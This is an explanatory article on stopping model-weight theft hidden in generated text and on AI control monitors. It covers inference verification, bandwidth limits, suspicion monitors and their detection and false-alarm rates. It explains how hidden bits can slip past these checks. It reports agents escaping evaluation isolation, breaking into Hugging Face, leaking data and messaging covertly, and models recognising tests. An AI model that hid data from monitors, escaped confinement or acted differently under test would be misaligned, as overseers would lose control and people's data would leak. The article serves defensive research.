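Fluent text with a hidden message can still pass a perplexity check. If the sender uses "track" and "schedule" equally often, the perplexity at that position averages 2.6. Random choices among the three words with no hidden message average 2.8, so the text with the message looks slightly more ordinary.

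A better filter would not solve the problem. Rinberg and colleagues cite a theorem that Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in 2002, assuming only that basic cryptography works. It shows that for any filter that runs in a reasonable time, messages can be hidden in text so that the filter flags it hardly more often than it flags honest text. The scheme in the theorem may be too slow to use, but the theorem shows that no filter that checks only the text can provide a general guarantee.

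### Fixing the random choices

Running a model to produce text is called inference. Rinberg and colleagues consider an intruder who controls the inference server and hides the model's weights in its replies to users. Their defence, inference verification, has a trusted machine recompute the replies and check whether the model could have produced them.

Recomputing helps because an honest server uses a random number generator to pick between "track" and "schedule", and a starting number called a seed determines the generator's output. Anyone who knows the seed can work out which word an honest server would have picked.

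Many servers pick words by Gumbel-max sampling. For each possible word i, the software takes the natural logarithm of its probability, adds a noise value gᵢ that it derives from the seed, and picks the word with the highest total:

score = ln pᵢ + gᵢ.

The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which makes each word win exactly as often as its probability requires. Over many seeds, "track" wins half the time. With one particular seed, the winner is fixed. The noise values in this table are invented:

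| Word | ln p | Noise from seed A | Score with seed A | Noise from seed B | Score with seed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| track | −0.69 | 0.10 | −0.59 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| schedule | −1.20 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| time | −1.61 | −0.20 | −1.81 | −0.20 | −1.81 |

With seed A, "schedule" has the highest score by a wide margin, so if the server sent "track", something went wrong. With seed B, "track" scores only 0.01 higher than "schedule", so an honest server might send either.

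The uncertainty arises because computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of addition depends on the chip and on how many requests the server is handling at once. Two machines that nobody has tampered with can therefore calculate slightly different probabilities, which is enough to change which of two nearly equal probabilities is higher.

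Such reversals are uncommon. Rinberg and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed and merged the replies into a tree that branched wherever two replies first differed. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation. When they ran a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on their own equipment, the share was 99.8%.

### How the check works

1. The system that passes messages between users and the server logs every request and reply, with the seed and the version of the model.
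2. A separate verification server picks some of the logged replies at random.
3. It passes each request and reply through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the probabilities of every possible token at every position. It uses the words that the server actually sent, because one different word would change all the later probabilities. It can process the whole text at once, so this is typically 3 to 10 times faster than writing the reply.
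4. It recreates the noise from the seed and estimates how likely an honest machine would have been to pick each token, with an allowance for rounding differences.
5. It flags tokens whose likelihood is below a threshold. The security team can then investigate, or the system can hold the reply back and generate a new one.

The check also limits how much an undetected sender can hide. Let Aₜ be the set of tokens that the verification server would accept at position t. A sender who wants to avoid a flag must pick from this set, so the whole reply can carry at most

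Σ log₂ |Aₜ| bits.

With seed A, the server accepts only "schedule", so the position carries no hidden information. With seed B, it accepts two words, so the position carries at most 1 bit. If a 100-token reply has two such near-ties and every other token is fixed, it can hide at most 2 bits, compared with 1,700 bits if all 100 tokens were free choices. The limit holds even if the sender and the recipient both know the seed.

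The estimate in step 4 is imperfect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, it gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test, which checks whether a token is among the model's most probable tokens, such as the top eight. They label a token "suspicious" if it fails only the first test and "dangerous" if it fails both. With a cutoff of eight, a suspicious token can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

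The guarantee holds only if the intruder cannot alter the logs, control the verification server, choose the seeds or predict which replies the server will check. The check doesn't cover other channels, such as the timing of replies.

### Results and the 200-day estimate

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with replies of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, they limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long.

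The false-positive rate at that setting was 0.01%, or one honest token in 10,000. The paper's abstract gives the rate as 10⁻², which would be 1%, but its graphs measure it in per cent. Even at this lower rate, about 5% of honest 500-token replies would contain at least one token labelled "dangerous" if the errors were independent.

The 200-fold figure overstates the method's benefit because it is measured against a theoretical maximum of about 17 bits per token. Only gibberish can carry that much, and a perplexity filter would already stop gibberish. Inference verification cuts the maximum to half a per cent of that, or 0.085 bits per token. If fluent text can hide 1 bit per token, the method slows a thief who already has to write fluently by a factor of about 12. But 0.085 bits is an upper limit for a sender who knows the seed and the model's exact probabilities, and Rinberg and colleagues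 expect real thefts to be much slower. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that an active attacker could reduce the slowdown to about 100 times (between 60 and 118, depending on the model).

Rinberg and colleagues apply the result to a model of 1 terabyte (TB) on a service that sends out "1000Gb" of text a day. They estimate that verification would lengthen the theft from about 1 day to more than 200. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is only 125 gigabytes, which would make the first figure 8 days. The estimate works if the unit is gigabytes, as elsewhere in the paper:

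- Without verification, 1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1,000 gigabytes a day = 1 day.
- With verification, 1,000 gigabytes ÷ 5 gigabytes a day = 200 days.

This estimate still treats every byte of text as a byte of stolen data. A typical English token takes up about four bytes, or 32 bits, but can carry only 17 bits of stolen data. Allowing for that, the theft would take nearly 2 days without verification and about a year with it.

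Verification on this scale needs little computing. If 1% of messages contain stolen data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. A service that sends 1 TB a day in 2-kilobyte messages sends 500 million messages a day, so the larger sample is about one message in 40,000.

### Checking continuously without constant false alarms

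Rinberg and colleagues score each token but leave the security team to decide how many flags should raise an alarm. A patient thief may leave only weak evidence in each reply, but a monitor that adds up evidence over time will eventually raise a false alarm if it checks often enough. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks is about 63%.

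In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, presented a monitor that can check after every reply without this problem. It treats the evidence like a gambler's winnings:

1. The researchers define an event, such as "the reply contains a token that differs from the recomputed one, and the recomputed token won by more than a set margin". Rounding can explain a reversed near-tie, but rarely a large gap.
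2. They measure how often honest replies trigger the event and take a cautious upper estimate, q.
3. The monitor starts with a score of 1. After each reply, it multiplies the score by 1 + λ(A − q), where A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The stake λ depends only on earlier replies.
4. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 200.

Suppose q is 20% and λ is 2. A reply with the event multiplies the score by 2.6, and one without it by 0.6. If honest replies trigger the event 20% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1, so the score behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets and cannot go into debt. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever turning 1 coin into 200. If a thief's replies trigger the event half the time, the score typically reaches 200 after about 24 replies.

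The full monitor averages the scores for seven margins. Allowing for errors in the estimates of q, the chance that it raises any false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs.

The researchers tested the method on four models by drawing 1,000 random sequences of 250 replies. They simulated thieves who did not know the seed and thieves who did. Those who know it can keep more of their changes within the variation that honest machines produce.

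| Model | Honest tokens that differ when recomputed | Typical replies before an alarm, thief without the seed | Highest rate tested, thief with the seed (bits per token) | Share of those thefts detected within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |

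The monitor detected every theft by a thief without the seed and raised no false alarms. It also worked against a thief with the seed on the two models whose honest results varied least, but it almost completely failed on the other two, where rounding differences made the theft easier to hide.

For comparison, the researchers tried raising an alarm at the first token labelled "dangerous". That rule missed every theft committed without the seed and raised a false alarm in at least 98% of honest sequences. Rinberg and colleagues had not recommended such a rule, but the result confirms that scores for single tokens are not enough.

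The researchers drew the honest sequences from a limited set of replies, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than 1,000 sequences might suggest. The 1% limit holds only while the mix of requests, the model and the equipment stay the same as when the researchers measured q. A change in what users ask for could make the monitor unreliable until somebody measures q again.

### Limits on outgoing bandwidth

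Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* pointed out in 2024 that model weights are far larger than most files worth protecting, which might make them much easier to secure. A company can limit how much data leaves the place where it stores the weights.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes egress bandwidth controls, which limit the flow of data out of the secure computing environments that hold model weights. Security systems can block unusually heavy outgoing traffic. Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" and expected to lower the limits over time, until a thief who had broken into its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed. Setting the limits also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. The company said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks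 with no outside connection.

Bandwidth limits slow the theft of model weights, but a thief can offset some of the delay by compressing the file. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (2024), found that thieves could compress weights by up to 16 times with little loss. At that rate, a 200-day theft would take under two weeks. That may still give defenders enough time to respond, since Rinberg and colleagues put the usual response time at hours to days.

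A company cannot tightly limit the number of replies it sends to users, because sending them is the purpose of the service. Inference verification instead limits how much information can be hidden in each reply.

In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic reported that it was running a prototype on its production systems to check that outputs came from a specific set of model weights. While building the prototype, the company added digital signatures to all its internal token traffic to detect changes to text moving between systems. The signatures had caught one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic has not published how often the prototype detects tampering or raises false alarms.

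### When the model itself leaks

Inference verification checks whether a text came from a particular model, given a particular context and seed. It therefore addresses only one of the four causes of a leak, a compromised server. Rinberg and colleagues say that it offers no defence if revealing the data is the model's "intended behavior".

If an intruder changed "on schedule" to "on track", the verification server would flag "track" unless the two words were nearly tied. But if the model itself followed the odd-or-even rule, the trusted copy would too, and the reply would pass.

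Prompt injection goes undetected for the same reason. The planted instructions are part of the logged context, so the trusted copy follows them too. An accidental leak also goes undetected, since the model did generate that text.

The logs could still help with those causes, because stored seeds make it easier to repeat a run with a different secret and the same random numbers. The overseer could give the trusted copy an even code and check whether it still accepted "track". Ordinary verification never changes the secret, so it cannot show what the secret affected.

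### A terabyte and a six-digit code

A low leak rate protects a large file but not a short secret, as with the covert channels that the 1985 guidelines rated. The table below compares the two for generated text, assuming that fluent text can hide 1 bit per token and that a service sends 250 billion tokens a day (1 TB of text at four bytes per token). The last row uses the highest rate at which thefts from Qwen3-30B-A3B went undetected in the October 2026 tests.

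| Restriction on the sender | Hidden bits per token | Tokens needed to leak the six-digit code | Time needed to leak a 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 2 | 2 days |
| The text must be fluent | 1 | 20 | 1 month |
| The text must pass inference verification | 0.085 | 235 | 1 year |
| The monitor must not detect the theft within 250 replies | 0.03 | 660 | 3 years |

Under inference verification, the code fits into 235 tokens, about the length of a short email. Even at the lowest rate, three replies of average length would be enough to hold it. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such low rates could slow the theft of weights but would not protect small secrets.

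Random sampling also works only against large thefts. Stealing a model takes billions of messages, so a small sample is almost certain to include some of them. Somebody who leaks the code needs only one message, and at a sampling rate of one in 40,000 the verification server would probably never check it. Checking every message would fix this, but a message that stayed within the accepted choices would still pass.

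To protect a short secret from a compromised server, an overseer needs to remove near-ties between tokens. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that when two or more tokens are nearly tied, the server could follow a fixed rule, such as taking the first alphabetically. The verification server would then have fewer alternatives to accept.

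## Monitors for models that may oppose their overseers

Inference verification cannot expose a model that leaks a secret of its own accord. Research on AI control addresses this case by looking for safeguards that would work even if a model were trying to defeat the people and programs that watch it.

The assumption is a precaution. Developers try to train models to be trustworthy, but they cannot yet reliably check whether they have succeeded. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a test model that the company deliberately trained to put flaws into code, but only under certain conditions. An audit of the model's behaviour missed the problem, but monitoring of its work detected it.

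UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests monitors in a game between two teams. The red team instructs an agent to do a harmful side task, such as stealing secrets, during its ordinary work. The blue team builds a monitor to catch the agent. In one version, the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and the monitor on the older, weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. The blue team had to keep the false-positive rate at 1%.

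Models have already moved private data when nobody told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in the company's security evaluations escaped their isolation in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Some agents copied private evaluation data from the site into a public dataset. The agents were mainly trying to cheat on their tests rather than harm their overseers, but they got around controls as a hostile model might.

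### What a monitor receives and returns

A suspicion monitor is usually another language model that reads a record of an agent's actions and estimates how likely it is that the agent did something harmful. In tests by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the monitor received the agent's official task, an instruction on what to look for, and a transcript of the run, but not the instructions that gave the agent a side task.

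The evidence can include:

- Actions, such as tool calls, commands and messages.
- Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, which many models produce before they act. It can reveal a plan that the actions conceal, if the model writes the plan down.
- Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) describes audits in which an investigator uses these numbers to look for signs that a model thinks it is in a test. Those audits cover test transcripts, not live traffic.

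METR's monitor returned a number from 0 to 1, and the researchers set the alarm threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate. A lower threshold would catch more side tasks but flag more harmless work. A flow check needs no threshold. For example, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor that answers every request from an agent with "allowed" or "denied".

### After an alarm

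Anthropic's main monitors review actions after they happen. According to Anthropic, a second stage discards 95% of the flags from one of the monitors, and researchers read about 50 cases a week. If they confirm a problem, they may undo its effects, search for similar cases or change the model's training. OpenAI's monitors now page staff directly. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

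Reviewing a model's actions after the fact is best suited to damage that can be undone. Anthropic expects its monitoring to help mainly "against the threats that we can recover from", partly because a model that attacked once would probably attack again and give the monitor another chance to catch it. But nobody can take leaked data back from its recipient. If the assistant in the running example sent the six-digit code to the partner, an alarm an hour later would still let the company change the code, but if it leaked a patient's medical history, there would be no way to change that history.

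Warnings also have to reach the right people. An OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about it. The company rebuilt the affected service and resumed its evaluations, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

### The six-digit code under both checks

A suspicion monitor estimates whether an agent's conduct looks harmful, while a flow check determines whether data with a given label may go to a given recipient. Their results can differ for the same message.

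The summary that says "on track" because the code is odd has ordinary wording, so a monitor that reads only actions would give it a low suspicion score. A monitor that also reads the assistant's reasoning might find the rule linking the phrase to the code, but only if the assistant wrote that rule down. A flow check blocks both this summary and the harmless one.

Now suppose the code opens a door at a test site, and the partner's engineer is stuck outside at midnight. The manager responsible for the code approves its release to the engineer. The assistant opens a confidential file, copies the code and emails it to the engineer at an outside address. A monitor without access to the approval could easily flag this as theft. A flow check allows the email because the manager's declassification added the engineer to the permitted readers.

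Finally, suppose the assistant books a call with the partner, in the morning if the code is odd and in the afternoon if it is even. Either time looks routine, so the suspicion monitor has little evidence of a leak. A flow check that gives the whole tool call the label of the context would block the booking. A check that follows only copied data, or one that does not cover the calendar, would allow it.

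### One leak in 100,000 actions

As with data loss prevention, most of a suspicion monitor's alarms can be false when leaks are rare. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which one is a real leak. The monitor detects 90% of leaks and has a false-positive rate of 1%:

- Expected true alarms: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9.
- Expected false alarms: 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000.

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is genuine. At ten minutes per alarm, people would need about 167 hours to review them all. Even perfect detection would raise the share of genuine alarms only to one in 1,000. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%.

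A second stage saves reviewers' time but can discard real leaks. Anthropic mixed five staged attacks into a day of real traffic, and its second stage brought four of them to researchers' attention. At those rates, the 1,000 false alarms in the example would fall to 50, and the expected true alarms would fall from 0.9 to 0.72. But five attacks are too few to give a reliable rate. In real use, the first stage flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage did not pass them on.

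### Giving the monitor facts about the data

A monitor could judge each action better if it also received the confidential sources that might have affected the action, the recipient's permissions and any record of approval. The midnight email would look less suspicious with the manager's approval attached. The odd-or-even summary would deserve a closer look, because the monitor would have evidence that the assistant had read the code.

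An overseer could also combine the monitor's alarms with those of a flow check. Suppose the flow check flags 95% of leaks, because it does not cover every channel, and 2% of harmless actions. If the two systems make mistakes independently, the 100,000 actions with one leak give these results:

| When the overseer investigates | Expected true alarms | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
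|---|---|---|---|
| The suspicion monitor flags the action | 0.90 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| The flow check flags the action | 0.95 | 2,000 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Both flag it | 0.86 | 20 | 1 in 24 |
| Either flags it | 0.995 | 2,980 | 1 in 3,000 |

If the two systems' mistakes were independent, investigating only when both raise an alarm would remove 98% of the suspicion monitor's false alarms and lose few true ones. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the flow check flags actions that could carry confidential data to an outsider, and many of those look suspicious even when they are harmless. If the monitor also flagged 10% of these harmless actions, there would be 200 false alarms instead of 20. A hostile model could also look for a leak that both systems miss.

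These rates are invented, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of a suspicion monitor's error rates with and without provenance facts. The closest result is that highlighting passages with GIF helped a small model judge prompt injections, but that test did not include a model that was hiding a leak.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Software narrowed the search by scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagging 9.2 million of them (1.9%). Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others of similar severity.

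The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but found only three of the incidents, because it overlooked some transcripts with internet access. A filter that misses an internet connection can hide a leak completely, because the monitor never receives the transcript. The larger search also relied on signs in the transcripts themselves, so it does not show how well an operating system's provenance records would work.

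### Published detection rates

Laboratories measure detection by giving a model a hidden side task and checking whether a monitor flags it. In June 2025, Anthropic tested 14 models on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of this kind. No model completed both the main task and the side task undetected in more than 30% of attempts, and most did so in less than 10%.

A model's low success rate does not necessarily mean the monitor is good, because many attempts fail for other reasons. Suppose a model completes both the main task and the side task in 20 of 100 attempts and escapes detection in five of those. Its success rate is 5%, but the monitor missed a quarter of the attempts in which the model completed both tasks.

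Anthropic's April 2026 report gives detection rates directly. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.6, which could read the other model's reasoning. The company tested it with and without the chance to write out its own reasoning before it reached a verdict:

| What the monitor reviewed | Share flagged without its own reasoning | Share flagged with its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena attempts by models that reasoned at length | 94% | 97% |
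| SHADE-Arena attempts by models that did not | 89% | 94% |
| Side tasks that Mythos Preview completed in Minimal-LinuxBench, another benchmark | 70% | 93% |
| Hard cases from MonitorBench, a benchmark for monitors | 90% | 87% |
| The same hard cases in much longer transcripts | 68% | 63% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The figures for ordinary traffic approximate the false-positive rate, since most of that traffic was presumably harmless. Letting the monitor reason improved detection in most of the tests but more than tripled the share of ordinary traffic it flagged.

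A METR employee also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses, and the best human-devised strategy evaded the monitor almost every time. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit the weaknesses unless it received details, and acknowledges that its protection relies significantly on keeping them secret.

Later models may be harder to monitor. *Covert Capabilities*, a summary of Anthropic's published test results, reports that Mythos Preview completed SHADE-Arena tasks undetected in about 4–5% of attempts, compared with 0–3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic published results in June with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Digital Applied's summary (2026), no Minimal-LinuxBench side task escaped a monitor that could read the model's reasoning, but 9.2% did when the model stopped describing what it was doing.

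In September, Anthropic ranked Claude Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested, both at completing side tasks undetected and at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If models get better at keeping plans out of their reasoning, monitors will have to rely more on other evidence.

The published rates do not separate data theft from other sabotage, so they only roughly indicate how often a monitor would catch a leak. The models were also told to carry out the side tasks, so the tests measure how well a model can hide but not whether it would choose to.

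A model with its own aims might behave well whenever it recognised a test. cheema reports that in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. Anthropic has published little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

### Results from real use

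OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation triggered the most serious alert level. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that outsiders can learn little from this last result if employees report only obvious misbehaviour. It also criticises Anthropic for publishing how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how often those attacks then pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. Anthropic's test with five attacks addresses that question, but it is very small. GovAI wants companies to report how much traffic they monitor, how many staged attacks reach reviewers, how many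 the reviewers escalate and how long detection takes.

Outside checks have been limited so far. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR describe their assessment as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

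### Reading for intent and covering every channel

Reading for intent is useful mainly because it can catch misuse that the labels don't cover. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through folder names in a software package service. A policy written in advance could easily have left folder names off its list of output channels. But one agent wrote in its reasoning that its actions were "arguably unauthorized", and a suspicion monitor could have flagged that remark without any information about the channel.

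OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on those evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate may overstate how well the system would handle a different incident.

A monitor that tries to infer a model's intent must interpret text the model wrote, which is a weakness because a more capable model may be better at making harmful conduct look innocent. A label check does not depend on the wording, so it does not have to be more capable than the model.

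That advantage lasts only while the check covers every channel and the model cannot break the software that enforces it. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service, which was part of the system meant to confine them, and used the service to reach the internet. Label checks are also software and can have similar flaws, which a more capable model is better at finding.

Suspicion monitors also have coverage gaps. In April, Anthropic's monitors read only samples of some internal traffic and did not cover most evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that the company had since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models.

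An overseer with both systems can use labels to block unauthorised flows and a suspicion monitor to examine the flows they allow. Releases under robust declassification need particular attention because a hostile model could use that exception to leak a secret without breaking any label rule.
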